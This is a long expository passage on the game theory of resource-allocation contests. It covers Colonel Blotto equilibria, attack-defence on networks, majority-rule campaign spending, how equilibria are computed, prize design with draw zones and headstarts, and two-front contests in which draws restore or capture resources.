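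Kovenock and Roberson explain that with three or more auction fronts, a pure equilibrium exists only if the stronger side's budget is at least n times the weaker side's, where n is the number of fronts. The stronger side can then match its opponent's entire force on every front. With any smaller advantage, the sides have to randomise.

### What a randomised plan contains

A randomised plan needs a distribution for each front, such as "any amount from 0 to 0.4, all equally likely". It also needs a rule linking the amounts on different fronts. Five independent draws from 0 to 0.4 add up to 1 on average, but they exceed 1 half the time, so a side with a budget of 1 can't draw the amounts independently. It has to correlate them so that every split fits the budget.

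Roberson handles these two tasks separately in *The Colonel Blotto game with applications to the economic, military and political sciences*. This works well under a sum rule, because a side's expected payoff depends only on the distributions for the individual fronts, and the correlation between them is needed only to stay within the budget. Under a threshold rule, the correlation also affects the chance of overall victory.

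### The sum rule and Roberson's solution

Émile Borel and Jean Ville solved the Colonel Blotto game for three fronts and equal budgets in 1938. Oliver Gross and Robert Wagner extended the solution to any number of equal fronts in 1950, still with equal budgets. Roberson solved it for unequal budgets in 2006. If there are at least three fronts of equal value, the stronger side's budget is 1 and r is at least 2/n, the equilibrium distributions are:

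- The stronger side sends each front an amount between 0 and 2/n, with all amounts equally likely.
- The weaker side leaves each front empty with probability 1 − r. Otherwise it draws an amount from the same range.

In the five-front example, the range is 0 to 0.4, and the weaker side leaves each front empty with probability 0.4. On average, the weaker side wins 1.5 fronts and the stronger side wins 3.5.

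Neither side can do better by changing its plan alone. Against the stronger side's plan, a force of y, up to 0.4, wins a front with probability y/0.4. The weaker side has a total force of 0.6, so its chances on the five fronts add up to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 however it divides that force, unless it puts more than 0.4 on one front and wastes the excess. Against the weaker side's plan, a positive force of x wins a front with probability 0.4 + 1.5x. The stronger side has a total force of 1, so its chances add up to 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 for any split that puts a positive force of at most 0.4 on each front.

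What remains is to find splits that have these distributions and fit the budgets. *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* (2021) describes this as often the hardest part of solving a Blotto game, but the example has a simple answer. The weaker side picks three of the five fronts at random, draws a number u between 0 and 1, and sends the three fronts

0.4u, 0.2(1 − u) and 0.4 − 0.2u

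in random order. The amounts always add up to 0.6. The first varies from 0 to 0.4, the second from 0 to 0.2 and the third from 0.2 to 0.4, so a front that receives force is equally likely to get any amount from 0 to 0.4. The stronger side can do the same on three random fronts. On the other two it sends z and 0.4 − z, with z drawn from 0 to 0.4, which brings its total to 1.

Kovenock and Roberson call the weaker side's behaviour a "guerrilla warfare" strategy, because it gives up some fronts at random to fight harder on the rest. The name does not refer to a low γ. If the five fronts were lotteries and the budgets stayed the same, the weaker side would cover every front and win 1.875 of them on average, which is more than it wins when luck plays no part.

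If r is below 2/n, the formula fails because the weaker side would sometimes have to send more than its whole budget to a single front. Roberson's solution uses different distributions in that range.

When fronts differ in value, each front's range is proportional to its value. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) uses an earlier result that this works exactly when no front's share of the total value exceeds r/2. With r = 0.6 and fronts worth 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, the condition just holds because the largest share equals r/2. The ranges then extend to 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the weaker side still expects 30% of the total value.

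The option to save resources can remove the stronger side's advantage, as it can on a lottery front. Suppose each of the five fronts is worth 0.2, in the same units as the resources. Kovenock and Roberson report a formula, from work by Dmitriy Kvasov and Roberson, under which each side then spends 0.5 and wins half the fronts on average, so neither makes a net gain.

### Attack and defence on auction fronts

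The all-needed side and the one-enough side randomise in very different ways. In *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, Kovenock and Roberson (2015) study an attacker and a defender who choose how much to spend. The defender wins ties. Suppose there are three targets, the defender must hold all of them, and the stakes are 4 for the defender and 1 for the attacker. One equilibrium is:

- The attacker stays out with probability 1/4. Otherwise it picks one target at random and sends a force between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely.
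- The defender draws one number between 0 and 1 and puts that much force on every target.

An attack succeeds half the time, so the system holds with probability 0.625. The defender spends 1.5 on average and has an expected payoff of 4 × 0.625 − 1.5 = 1. The attacker succeeds with probability 0.375 and spends 0.375 on average, so its expected payoff is 0.

The attacker strikes only one target because the defences match. An attack of 0.6 on a single target succeeds with probability 0.6. Adding an attack of 0.4 on another target raises the cost to 1 without improving the chance of success, because whenever 0.4 is enough to win, 0.6 is too. It would also be an equilibrium plan for the defender to draw a separate force for each target. The two attacks would then succeed with probability 0.76, at a cost of 1, so the attacker would lose 0.24 on average. Kovenock and Roberson prove that the attacker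 strikes at most one target in every equilibrium of this game.

Who sometimes gives up depends on the stakes. If the defender's stake is more than n times the attacker's, the attacker stays out with probability

1 − n × attacker's stake / defender's stake

If the defender's stake is less than n times the attacker's, where n is the number of targets, the attacker always attacks and the defender sometimes leaves every target undefended. With three targets, a defender's stake of 2 and an attacker's stake of 1, the defender does this a third of the time. The defender's expected payoff is zero, and the attacker's is 1/3.

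A backup makes a target less attractive to the attacker. Suppose one of the three targets in the first example gets a backup, so that the attacker has to win both parts to disable it. The attacker then stays out 37.5% of the time. When it attacks, it chooses the target with the backup 20% of the time and each of the others 40% of the time. The defender protects only one of the two parts, chosen at random, and its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.5.

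### Attack and defence on lottery fronts

When the targets are lottery fronts, a pure equilibrium exists if the defender's stake is at least n − 1 times the attacker's. For smaller stakes, Clark and Konrad found an equilibrium in which only the defender randomises. Kovenock and Roberson give the formulas. The attacker always sends the same force to every target:

(n − 1)^(n−1) / n^(n+1) × defender's stake

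The defender either sends n − 1 times as much to every target or leaves them all empty. It defends with probability

defender's stake / ((n − 1) × attacker's stake)

Suppose there are three targets and each side has a stake of 1. The attacker sends 0.049 to every target. The defender sends 0.099 to every target half the time and nothing otherwise. When it defends, it holds each target with probability 2/3 and the whole system with probability 0.296. It also spends 0.296 in total, so on average it gains nothing by defending. Overall, the system holds 15% of the time, and the attacker's expected payoff is 0.704.

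If the attacker's stake rises from 1 to 2, the attacking and defending forces stay the same, but the defender defends a quarter of the time instead of half. An analyst who looked only at the size of the attacks would miss that the attacker now values winning twice as much.

### Majority rule on three fronts

Under majority rule, a side can't judge a plan from the distribution of forces on each front alone. Balázs Szentes and Robert Rosenthal dealt with this problem in *Three-object two-bidder simultaneous auctions* (2003), where two bidders compete for three objects and each wants any two. Kovenock and Roberson adapted the solution to fronts where both sides pay for the forces they send, win or lose.

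Suppose a majority is worth 2. Each side picks a random point on the surface of a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, whose corners are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The side then squares the point's three coordinates and sends one of the results to each front. The table shows what happens at three of these points when the opponent uses the same plan.

| Point on the surface | Forces sent | Total cost | Chance of winning at least two fronts |
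|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) | 0.444, 0.444, 0.444 | 1.333 | 0.667 |
| (2/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.444, 0.111, 0.111 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The chance of winning is half the cost at every point on the surface. Since the prize is worth 2, both sides break even on average. Szentes and Rosenthal also show that no split outside the plan does better.

In this plan, the forces on any two fronts are statistically independent, but the three together are not. If a side kept the same distribution for each front but drew all three forces independently, its opponent could send 0.444 to each front and win a majority with probability 0.741, for an expected prize of 1.481 at a cost of 1.333.

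With fixed and equal budgets, the three-front majority contest is much simpler, because any solution of the Colonel Blotto game also solves it. When both sides spend everything, neither can win all three fronts, since that would take a larger total, so each side wins either one front or two (ties have probability zero in equilibrium). A side's average number of wins is therefore 1 plus its chance of a majority, and a plan that maximises its average wins also maximises that chance. Each side can use the three-number recipe from the five-front example, scaled up to a budget of 1, and wins a majority half the time. In *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*, Weinstein (2012) constructs another simple plan for this contest, in which the possible splits lie along lines instead of filling an area as in the classic solutions.

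The argument fails when budgets are unequal, because the stronger side can win all three fronts. It also fails with five fronts, where a side can win anything from one to four. For example, the weaker side's strategy for five fronts is optimal under a sum rule, but it sends force to exactly three fronts, so under majority rule the side would have to win all three.

### More fronts and unequal budgets under majority rule

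In 2010, Kovenock and Roberson called majority contests on auction fronts "largely an open question", with solutions only for three fronts and evenly matched sides. Later work has produced partial results, but no general formula like Roberson's.

Weinstein gives results on how much each side can expect in the two-out-of-three contest when the budgets differ. Barelli, Govindan and Wilson, in *Competition for a Majority*, address the more basic question of whether an equilibrium exists. Nash's theorem doesn't settle this when budgets are divisible, because a tiny increase in force can turn a tie into a win. The paper gives conditions under which such games have an equilibrium and a value that doesn't depend on how ties are resolved, and applies them to Blotto games.

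*Majoritarian Blotto contests with asymmetric battlefields* analyses contests with one large front and several small ones, where a side wins by taking fronts worth more than half the total value. In equilibrium, the large front receives, on average, a share of a side's force that exceeds its share of the total value. In the cases worked out for the experiment, there is also a probability above 90% that a side spreads its force over more fronts than it needs to win, since a side that concentrated on the smallest winning combination could not win if it lost any one of those fronts.

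*Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* (2019) computes approximate solutions for a side that wants to guarantee at least a certain total with at least a certain probability, such as 270 electoral votes with probability 0.5. It uses this goal because a plan that maximises the average number of electoral votes can be a poor way to reach 270.

### Computing a solution

When forces come in whole units, each side has a finite number of splits, but that number grows quickly. A side with 100 soldiers and ten fronts has about 4.3 trillion. Standard methods for zero-sum games need a list of every split, so they are impractical for contests of this size.

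Under a sum rule, an algorithm can avoid the list by working with the distributions for single fronts. E. M. L. Beale and G. P. M. Heselden tried an early version of this idea in 1962. According to *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025), they solved an easier game where budgets only have to hold on average, and used the answer as an approximation. *From Duels to Battefields* (2016) gave the first exact method whose running time grows only as a power of the numbers of soldiers and fronts, but it was too slow to use in practice. Later in 2016, *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game* reduced the problem to a linear program of manageable size and solved cases that earlier methods could not.

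One way to keep the program small is to treat a randomised plan as a flow through a network. Each point records how many fronts a side has already supplied and how many soldiers it has used, and each link represents sending some number of soldiers to the next front. A complete path is one split, and every path stays within the budget. For 100 soldiers and ten fronts, the program needs about 41,000 links instead of trillions of splits.

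A faster alternative is to let the two sides learn from repeated play. In *Sampling Equilibria* (2022), each side shifts probability towards splits that would have done well in earlier rounds. In a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium. When sides pay for their forces, *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (Kaźmierowski, 2024) turns the contest into an ordinary Blotto game with one extra front.

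For divisible budgets, Bichler and Ghosh give an efficient method for approximating an equilibrium as closely as desired. It works for any two budgets and any front values, as long as both sides value each front equally. When no front's share of the value exceeds r/2, their method finds an exact equilibrium in time proportional to the number of fronts.

Bichler and Ghosh also warn that a common shortcut, dividing the budgets into small units and solving the resulting game exactly, may not give a nearly correct answer for divisible forces. They construct a game with two fronts in which one side can gain a twelfth of the total value by using amounts between the units, however small the units are. Turning a tie into a win takes a whole unit when forces are allocated in units, whereas a side with divisible forces can do it on several fronts with a tiny extra amount on each. A solution found with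 whole units therefore needs testing against replies that use fractions of a unit.

These methods depend on the contest being constant-sum. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, show that without this property, finding an equilibrium with even two fronts can be as hard as finding one in an arbitrary two-player game, for which nobody knows a fast general method. The same difficulty arises with five players who value the fronts differently and share the value of a front when they tie.

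### When the weaker side gains by opening new fronts

On auction fronts, a badly outnumbered side can sometimes gain by adding fronts. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) models a contest in which both sides can add fronts before they divide their forces. The weaker side adds fronts only if the gap in resources exceeds a threshold, and the stronger side never does.

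Roberson's solution shows where such a threshold comes from. Under a sum rule with equal fronts, the weaker side's expected share of the fronts cannot exceed r/2, and it reaches that ceiling once r is at least 2/n. If r is 0.3 and there are three fronts, the stronger side can put a third of its budget on each, which is more than its opponent has in total, so the weaker side wins nothing. With seven fronts, 2/n is 0.286 and the weaker side wins 15% of them on average, a share that an eighth front would not raise. If r is 0.6, the weaker side is already at its ceiling with five fronts, so a sixth would not raise its share.

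This argument assumes that the larger force always wins. On identical lottery fronts, the weaker side's share is r/(1 + r) regardless of the number of fronts, so opening another brings no advantage.

A side that needs to win only one front benefits from extra targets for a different reason, because each one gives it another way to win. On auction fronts, with a stake of 4 for the defender and 1 for the attacker, the defender's expected payoff is 2 with two targets, 1 with three and 0 with four. The attacker's expected payoff is 0 with two to four targets and 0.2 with five.

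### Fronts with different amounts of luck

Most exact solutions assume either that all fronts are lottery fronts or that all are auction fronts. Kovenock and Roberson note that when equally matched sides choose how much to spend on a single front, any γ above 2 allows equilibria with the same payoffs as on an auction front. They expected attack and defence with a high γ to resemble the auction case too, but in 2012 they called the full solution an open problem.

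Combining the two kinds of front can make a fixed split stable again. Suppose there is one auction front and one lottery front of equal value, both sides have equal budgets, the sum rule applies, and a coin toss decides ties and empty fronts. If both sides send everything to the auction front, each wins one front on average. A side that moves any force to the lottery front wins that front for certain but loses the auction front, so it gains nothing. With unequal budgets, this split is not stable, because the weaker side is certain to lose the auction front and would do better by moving to the lottery front.

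Algorithms are more flexible than formulas, and the learning method from *Sampling Equilibria* works with any success function on each front under a sum rule. Valles and Beaglehole (2024) applied it to the American presidential elections of 2008 and 2020 in *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting by a generalized Colonel Blotto game*. The best reply to either party's actual spending was to concentrate on some states and accept a lower chance in others. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) goes further and treats each front as a smaller game whose payoffs depend on the forces the two sides have sent there.

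With only two fronts, an analyst can list a hundred or so splits for each side and solve the resulting game by linear programming. For the running example in which the stronger side must win both fronts, which has no pure equilibrium, calculation gives this mixed equilibrium:

- The stronger side always sends 62% of its budget to the conventional front.
- The weaker side sends everything to the guerrilla front with probability 0.33. With probability 0.67, it sends 74% to the conventional front.

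The stronger side wins both fronts with probability 0.465, whichever of its two splits the weaker side uses. This chance would fall to 0.452 if the stronger side divided its budget evenly, and to 0.460 if it sent 70% to the conventional front. Only the weaker side has to randomise. The failed candidate, in which both sides sent 66% to the conventional front, gave the stronger side a chance of 0.469. An analyst who accepted that candidate without testing it would have misjudged the stronger side's chance by less than half a percentage point, but would have missed that the weaker side abandons the conventional front completely a third of the time.

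## Majority contests in which each side chooses its spending

On a single lottery front between equal sides, neither side has any reason to randomise. With several lottery fronts, sides may still need to randomise if they choose how much to spend and whoever wins the most fronts takes the whole prize. Election campaigns are the standard example, since a candidate needs a majority of districts and the money spent in a district is gone whether or not the candidate wins there.

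Snyder (1989), in *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, compared two goals for a party in a legislative election: maximising its expected number of seats and maximising its chance of winning a majority. These goals can lead to qualitatively different behaviour. Klumpp and Polborn (2005), in *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, applied the majority goal to American presidential primaries and worked out what happens as the number of districts grows.

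### Spending on each front

Suppose the prize is worth 1, each unit of force costs 1 for both sides, and all fronts are identical lottery fronts. As with fixed budgets, an extra unit on a front adds γ·p(1 − p)·V/x to a side's expected payoff, where V is the front's pivot value. The side can now save that unit, so it spends until the gain equals the cost of 1. With equal sides p is one half and γ is 1, which gives

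spending per front = V/4

With three fronts, V is 0.5, the probability that each side wins one of the other two. Each side therefore spends 1/8 on each front, or 3/8 in total.

| Fronts | Pivot value | Spending per front | Each side's total | Each side's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.469 (15/32) | 0.031 |
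| 6 | 0.313 | 0.078 | 0.469 (15/32) | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.313 | 0.078 | 0.547 (35/64) | −0.047 |

Five and six fronts give the same total spending because an equal score splits the prize. If a six-front contest were settled by striking out one front at random and counting the other five, a side that had won four or more fronts would still have a majority, and a 3–3 score would become 3–2 for either side with equal probability. Each side's expected share of the prize is therefore the same in both contests for any ratio of forces, as long as each side spreads its force evenly.

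Under a sum rule with the same total prize, each of n fronts would be worth 1/n. Each side would spend 1/(4n) per front, or 0.25 in total regardless of n. Kovenock and Roberson note that under majority rule the pivot value falls more slowly, roughly as 1/√n. Four times as many fronts would therefore about double the total spending in the formula.

### Why the pure equilibrium disappears at seven fronts

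In the candidate equilibrium with seven fronts, each side would spend 0.547 for an even chance at a prize worth 1. Either side would do better to spend nothing, so this is not an equilibrium, and no other pure equilibrium exists. Kovenock and Roberson credit Snyder with the pure equilibrium for up to five fronts, and Klumpp and Polborn with the proof that none exists for seven or more.

Luck matters less to the overall result when there are more fronts, because independent luck on separate fronts tends to average out. A side with 10% more force on every lottery front wins each one with probability 0.524. Its chance of winning a majority is 0.552 with 7 fronts, 0.684 with 101 and 0.934 with 1,001. A small increase in spending can therefore bring a large gain when there are many fronts.

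This makes the seven-front result an instance of the earlier limit on a single front, where equal sides each spend γ/4 and a pure equilibrium requires γ to be at most 2. Total spending of 0.469 per side corresponds to a γ of 1.875, and 0.547 to a γ of 2.19. Seven lottery fronts under majority rule therefore respond to a small advantage as sharply as one front that is too decisive for a pure equilibrium.

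A lower γ allows a pure equilibrium with more fronts. Spending is γ times the amounts in the table, so with seven fronts a pure equilibrium exists if γ is at most 32/35, or about 0.91. If γ is 0.5, Klumpp and Polborn find that one exists with up to 23 fronts. They approximate the largest number of fronts as 2π/γ². Costs that rise faster than spending have a similar effect. Kuang and Lu show that if a side's cost is the square of its total force, their results hold with γ halved.

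Beyond the limit, both sides randomise their spending. Klumpp and Polborn prove that equal sides then each spend half the prize on average, so neither makes a net gain. They use this to explain why parties hold primaries in sequence. With three lottery districts, two candidates together spend 0.75 of the prize if all the districts vote at once, but an average of 0.64 if they vote one after another. The winner of the first district outspends the loser by three to one in the second, and the contest often ends there. With many districts, each candidate can expect a net gain of about 0.18 of the prize if the districts vote in sequence, and none if they vote at once.

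### Reducing many fronts to one choice

Kuang and Lu study contests with any number of identical fronts and γ at most 1. The two sides split a fixed prize according to how many fronts each wins. The rule for splitting it is the same for both sides, and winning another front never reduces a side's share. The sides may face different unit costs. Kuang and Lu prove that every such contest has an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium each side divides its force equally among the fronts, though it may randomise the total.

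The proof builds on the averaging argument of Fan and colleagues, by which an even split is the best reply to an opponent who also splits evenly. To rule out the remaining possibility, that both sides split unevenly in equilibrium, Kuang and Lu add the opponent's cost to each side's payoff. This doesn't change either side's best plan, because neither can affect what its opponent pays, but it makes the two payoffs always add up to the prize. In a constant-sum game, a plan from one equilibrium is also a best reply to the opponent's plan from any other. So if one equilibrium has even splits, every other equilibrium plan must be a best reply to an even split, and must therefore be even itself.

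Finding that first equilibrium takes some care because the payoff jumps when neither side spends anything. Kuang and Lu add a small amount to both totals to remove the jump, then let that amount shrink to zero.

Each side now has only one number to choose. Let t be its total force divided by its opponent's. It wins each front with probability t^γ/(1 + t^γ), and its expected share of the prize follows from the chances of each score. For majority rule on three lottery fronts, the share is

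t²(t + 3)/(1 + t)³

The many-front contest reduces to a single front with an unusual success function. At low values of t, this function rises slowly at first and then faster, so a modest effort may not be worthwhile for a side with higher costs.

Suppose one side pays 0.5 per unit of force and the other pays 1. In any pure equilibrium, both sides would spend the same amount, so the lower-cost side would have twice the force. Each would spend 0.296, but the higher-cost side would win only 25.9% of the time, too seldom to cover its spending, so it would do better to stay out. In the actual equilibrium, the lower-cost side commits a total force of 0.528, while the higher-cost side commits 0.341 with probability 0.77 and nothing otherwise. When the higher-cost side competes, it wins with probability 0.341, which just covers its spending. The lower-cost side wins 74% of the time and has an expected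 payoff of 0.47.

With three lottery fronts, the higher-cost side starts staying out of the contest once its opponent's unit cost falls below about 65% of its own. With five fronts, the threshold is about 93%, so even a small cost difference can eliminate the pure-strategy equilibrium.

### Up to six fronts, and from seven

Kuang and Lu prove that, with at most six fronts, the contest has exactly one equilibrium under every rule in this family. In that equilibrium, at most one side randomises, and if a side does randomise, it uses exactly two spending totals.

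The proof extends the tangent test for pure equilibria to sides that randomise. A randomising side must do equally well with every total it uses, so a single line must touch the curve of its expected share against t at each of those totals and never pass below the curve. With up to six fronts, Kuang and Lu show that at most one such line touches the curve more than once, and that it touches at exactly two points. Both sides must also spend the same amount on average, which determines how often the randomising side uses each total.

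With five or fewer fronts, only the side with higher costs can randomise, but with six, the lower-cost side can be the one that does. Suppose there are six lottery fronts, and the sides split the prize equally unless one of them wins all six. If one side's unit cost is half the other's, the higher-cost side always commits a total of 0.089, while the lower-cost side commits 0.095 with probability 0.53 and 0.272 with probability 0.47. These totals reflect separate incentives to avoid losing every front and to win them all.

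With seven fronts, a line can touch the curve at three points, and the probabilities are then no longer fully determined. Kuang and Lu construct a prize rule for which this happens. In their example, one side's unit cost is a ninth of the other's, and this lower-cost side always commits 0.569. The higher-cost side can always commit a ninth of its opponent's force, or it can stay out with probability 5/9 and otherwise commit a quarter of its opponent's force. It can also mix these two plans in any proportion, so it may take part anywhere from 44% to 100% of the time. Each side's average spending and expected payoff are the same in all these equilibria, and Kuang and Lu prove that this is true of all equilibria of any one contest.

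Seven is also the smallest number of fronts at which both sides can randomise how much they commit. If costs are equal and the sides split the prize unless one wins all seven lottery fronts, each side commits 0.035 with probability 0.94 and about four times as much otherwise.

Majority rule has a unique equilibrium for any number of fronts and any cost difference. With seven or more lottery fronts, both sides randomise over infinitely many spending totals, some arbitrarily close to zero. Kuang and Lu disprove Klumpp and Polborn's earlier claim that spending in such an equilibrium stays above some positive minimum, but confirm that equal sides make no net gain.

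In this range, when unit costs are unequal, the lower-cost side randomises exactly as it would against an equal opponent. Let c be the lower unit cost divided by the higher one. The higher-cost side stays out with probability 1 − c and otherwise uses the same distribution of force as its opponent. If c is 0.5, the higher-cost side stays out half the time and wins a quarter of the time. Its expected payoff is zero, while the lower-cost side's is half the prize.

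The stronger side's advantage therefore does not grow with the number of fronts. A candidate whose money is 20% more effective than the opponent's wins with probability 0.583. Klumpp and Polborn derived this figure for a very large number of districts, and Kuang and Lu's result shows that it is exact for seven or more lottery fronts. With fixed and equal budgets, the same candidate would win a majority of 1,001 districts with probability 0.998. When both candidates can choose their spending, the stronger one saves money and the weaker one sometimes matches it, so the result remains uncertain.

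### Draw zones and headstarts

An organiser who sets the prize rule may want both sides to commit as much force as possible. For example, a government that funds competing research teams may benefit from the loser's work as well as the winner's. Fan and colleagues find that, among rules that treat both sides alike, majority rule with a tie margin maximises total force. Scores within the margin form a draw zone, in which the sides split the prize equally.

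The result requires γ to be at most 1/⌈n/2⌉, where n is the number of fronts and the brackets mean rounding up. For seven fronts, the limit is 1/4. Within this limit, every rule they consider has a single pure equilibrium. The prize rule affects how much force the sides commit but not the ratio of their forces, so their chances on each front stay the same. Total force is proportional to the pivot value of a front, so the organiser only has to make that value as large as possible.

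Suppose one side wins each of seven fronts with probability 0.8. Under majority rule, a front matters only if the other six split 3–3, which happens 8% of the time. If the stronger side instead needs six wins for the whole prize, a front decides half the prize when that side wins exactly five of the other six, which happens 39% of the time. The weaker side gets half the prize by winning two fronts, which is a realistic target.

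The table gives the pivot value of a front for three chances that the stronger side wins it.

| Rule with seven fronts | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.313 | 0.185 | 0.082 |
| Whole prize for five wins, otherwise an equal split | 0.234 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Whole prize for six wins, otherwise an equal split | 0.094 | 0.156 | 0.197 |
| Best headstart for the weaker side | 0.313 | 0.324 | 0.393 |

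When the sides are equal and the number of fronts is odd, ordinary majority rule is best. A draw zone helps only when the sides are very unequal. With seven fronts, a draw zone does better than majority rule once the stronger side's chance of winning each front exceeds about 0.69. At γ = 1/4, that requires the weaker side's unit cost to be about 24 times its opponent's, and a lower γ requires an even larger gap. With three fronts and γ = 0.5, the cost ratio has to be about 14. An organiser therefore has little reason to add a draw zone in most of the contests the theorem covers. Whether a draw zone helps more at higher values of γ is an open question.

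The October 2026 version of Fan and colleagues' paper also covers rules that treat the sides differently. The best such rule gives the weaker side a headstart, which may be zero. The stronger side takes the whole prize if it wins a set number of fronts, and otherwise the weaker side takes it. If there are n fronts and the stronger side has a chance p of winning each one, that number is np rounded down, plus one. With seven fronts and p = 0.8, the stronger side needs six wins and the weaker side needs two. A clean-technology grant programme in New Jersey does something loosely similar, giving ten extra points to qualifying applicants who have not had certain earlier awards.

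A headstart can draw out more force than a draw zone because it puts the whole prize at the most likely decisive score. A rule that treats both sides alike can put only half there and the other half at the mirror-image score. Equal treatment can therefore reduce total force by up to half, though with an odd number of fronts it does not reduce it at all if the higher unit cost is at most about 7.4 times the lower one. The headstart results require the stricter condition for rules favouring one side, that γ is at most 1/n.

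### When the fronts differ

Kuang and Lu's main results and all of Fan and colleagues' prize-design results assume identical fronts with γ at most 1. The running example, with γ at 2 and 0.5, meets neither condition. With two fronts, however, majority rule is the same as a sum rule in which each front is worth half the prize, so the example is still easy to solve when unit costs are equal. If the prize is worth 1 and each side keeps what it doesn't spend, each spends 0.25 on the conventional front and 0.0625 on the guerrilla front. The weaker side's budget of 0.5 covers this, so both sides have an expected payoff of 0.1875. This shortcut doesn't work with more fronts, because majority rule then links them.

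When γ is above 1, an even split of force may not be an equilibrium, even if the fronts are identical. Kuang and Lu give an example with three fronts, γ = 2, equal costs and a prize that the sides split equally unless one wins all three. A force of 1/8 on every front passes the test for changes in total force, and each side has an expected payoff of 0.125. But a side that puts 1/4 on one front and nothing on the others has a 0.8 probability of winning that front and so half the prize, which raises its expected payoff to 0.15. An equilibrium still exists for any γ, and all equilibria still give the same expected payoffs, but the analyst has to consider uneven splits of force.

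Klumpp and Polborn solve one case in which the fronts differ. One candidate is certain to win some districts, and neither side spends anything there. If these districts make up a tenth of the total and the rest are lottery fronts, that candidate's chance of winning a majority approaches 0.6 as the number of districts grows.

When fronts differ less extremely, the marginal conditions still give a candidate equilibrium, but it can fail when there are very few fronts. Suppose two parties contest three lottery districts, and one party's spending counts four times as much as the other's in two of them. Under the marginal conditions, both parties spend 0.08 in each district. The disadvantaged party then wins a majority with probability 0.2 but spends 0.24 in total, so it would do better to stay out.

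If the two parties had fixed and equal budgets instead, splitting them evenly over the three districts would be an equilibrium. Under a sum rule, both would put 44% into the one district where neither has an advantage. Majority rule makes that district less attractive because the favoured party often wins the other two, in which case the close district's result doesn't affect who wins overall. In *Optimal Campaigning in Presidential Elections*, Strömberg similarly advises American presidential candidates to spend most in states that are likely to be both decisive in the Electoral College and very close. Strömberg estimates these chances from state opinion polls available in September of the election year.

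## Deciding what follows a draw

Draws are common in contests on two fronts. In the running example, when both sides use the same split, they win one front each 45% of the time. An analyst therefore has to decide what follows a draw. The sides might get back what they had, keep what they captured, or fight again.

De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues study all three possibilities in their two-front contest, where a side that wins both fronts takes all the resources. They define two games that differ in what happens after a draw. In the restoring game, both sides get back what they had. In the capture game, each side takes all the forces sent to the front it won. Most of their numerical results use γ = 5 on the conventional front (the running example uses 2) and γ = 0.5 on the guerrilla front.

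### When a draw restores resources

In the restoring game, the stronger side gains r if it wins both fronts and loses 1 if it loses both. A draw changes nothing. If p and q are its chances on the two fronts, its expected gain is

r·pq − (1 − p)(1 − q)

In the running example, this comes to 0.5 × 0.469 − 0.083, or 0.151, so the stronger side expects to end up with 1.151 and the weaker side with 0.349.

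The running example has a pure equilibrium under this rule, with both sides sending 75.7% of their forces to the conventional front. When γ on that front is 5, the candidate split is 62.4%, but it is not an equilibrium because the weaker side expects 0.229 from it and 0.268 from sending everything to the guerrilla front. At γ = 5, a force half the size of its opponent's wins only 3 times in 100, so the weaker side's troops are nearly useless on the conventional front.

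De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues prove that the candidate is an equilibrium when the two budgets are close to equal. For γ = 5 and 0.5, they find numerically that the candidate is an equilibrium only when r is above 0.776. In the running example, where the weaker side has a realistic chance on the conventional front, the same test gives a lower limit of about 0.25.

### When each side keeps the fronts it wins

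In the capture game, each front is a separate fight for the forces that both sides sent there, so the larger force gains on average on the conventional front and the smaller force on the guerrilla front. The stronger side can benefit from both by sending most of its budget to the conventional front and only a small force to the guerrilla front.

The weaker side then does best to send everything to the guerrilla front. It will lose on average there, but any troops it moved to the conventional front would face a far larger army. The stronger side only has to decide how small its own guerrilla force should be. Let z be the weaker side's guerrilla force divided by the stronger side's. The best ratio solves

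γ(1 + z) = 1 + z^γ

where γ is the technology parameter of the guerrilla front. For γ = 0.5, the solution is z = 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83.

When r is 0.5, the stronger side therefore sends 0.5/5.83 = 0.086 to the guerrilla front and 0.914 to the conventional front. It is unopposed on the conventional front, so it is certain to keep the 0.914. On the guerrilla front it risks 0.086 to win 0.5 and succeeds with probability 0.293. Its expected holding is 0.914 + 0.293 × 0.586 = 1.086, which leaves 0.414 for the weaker side. The weaker side would have been better off without a fight, but it cannot choose that in this game.

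The value of z depends only on γ for the guerrilla front. The running example therefore has the same equilibrium as the case with γ = 5, even though its conventional front is less decisive.

This equilibrium disappears when the budgets are too similar. For γ = 5 and 0.5, de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues find that it exists only when r is below 0.791. Above that limit, the weaker side does better to move almost its whole force to the conventional front, where it has a good chance of capturing most of its opponent's resources. With the running example's γ of 2, that move becomes attractive at a lower r, about 0.63.

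The weaker side can't win both fronts in this equilibrium, because it has left one empty. It can only force a draw, which happens with probability 0.707. Each draw makes the two sides more equal:

1. The sides start with 1 and 0.5.
2. After one draw they have 0.914 and 0.586, a ratio of 0.641. This is below 0.791, so they fight again in the same way.
3. After a second draw they have 0.814 and 0.686, a ratio of 0.843. The game no longer has a pure equilibrium, and the authors say that peace follows.

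The probability of two draws in a row is 0.707², or 0.5. Otherwise, the stronger side takes everything. The next table shows the same calculation for other starting ratios, again for γ = 5 and 0.5.

| Starting resource ratio r | Draws before "peace" | Probability of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.791 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.605 to 0.791 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 0.474 to 0.605 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 0.378 to 0.474 | 3 | 0.354 |

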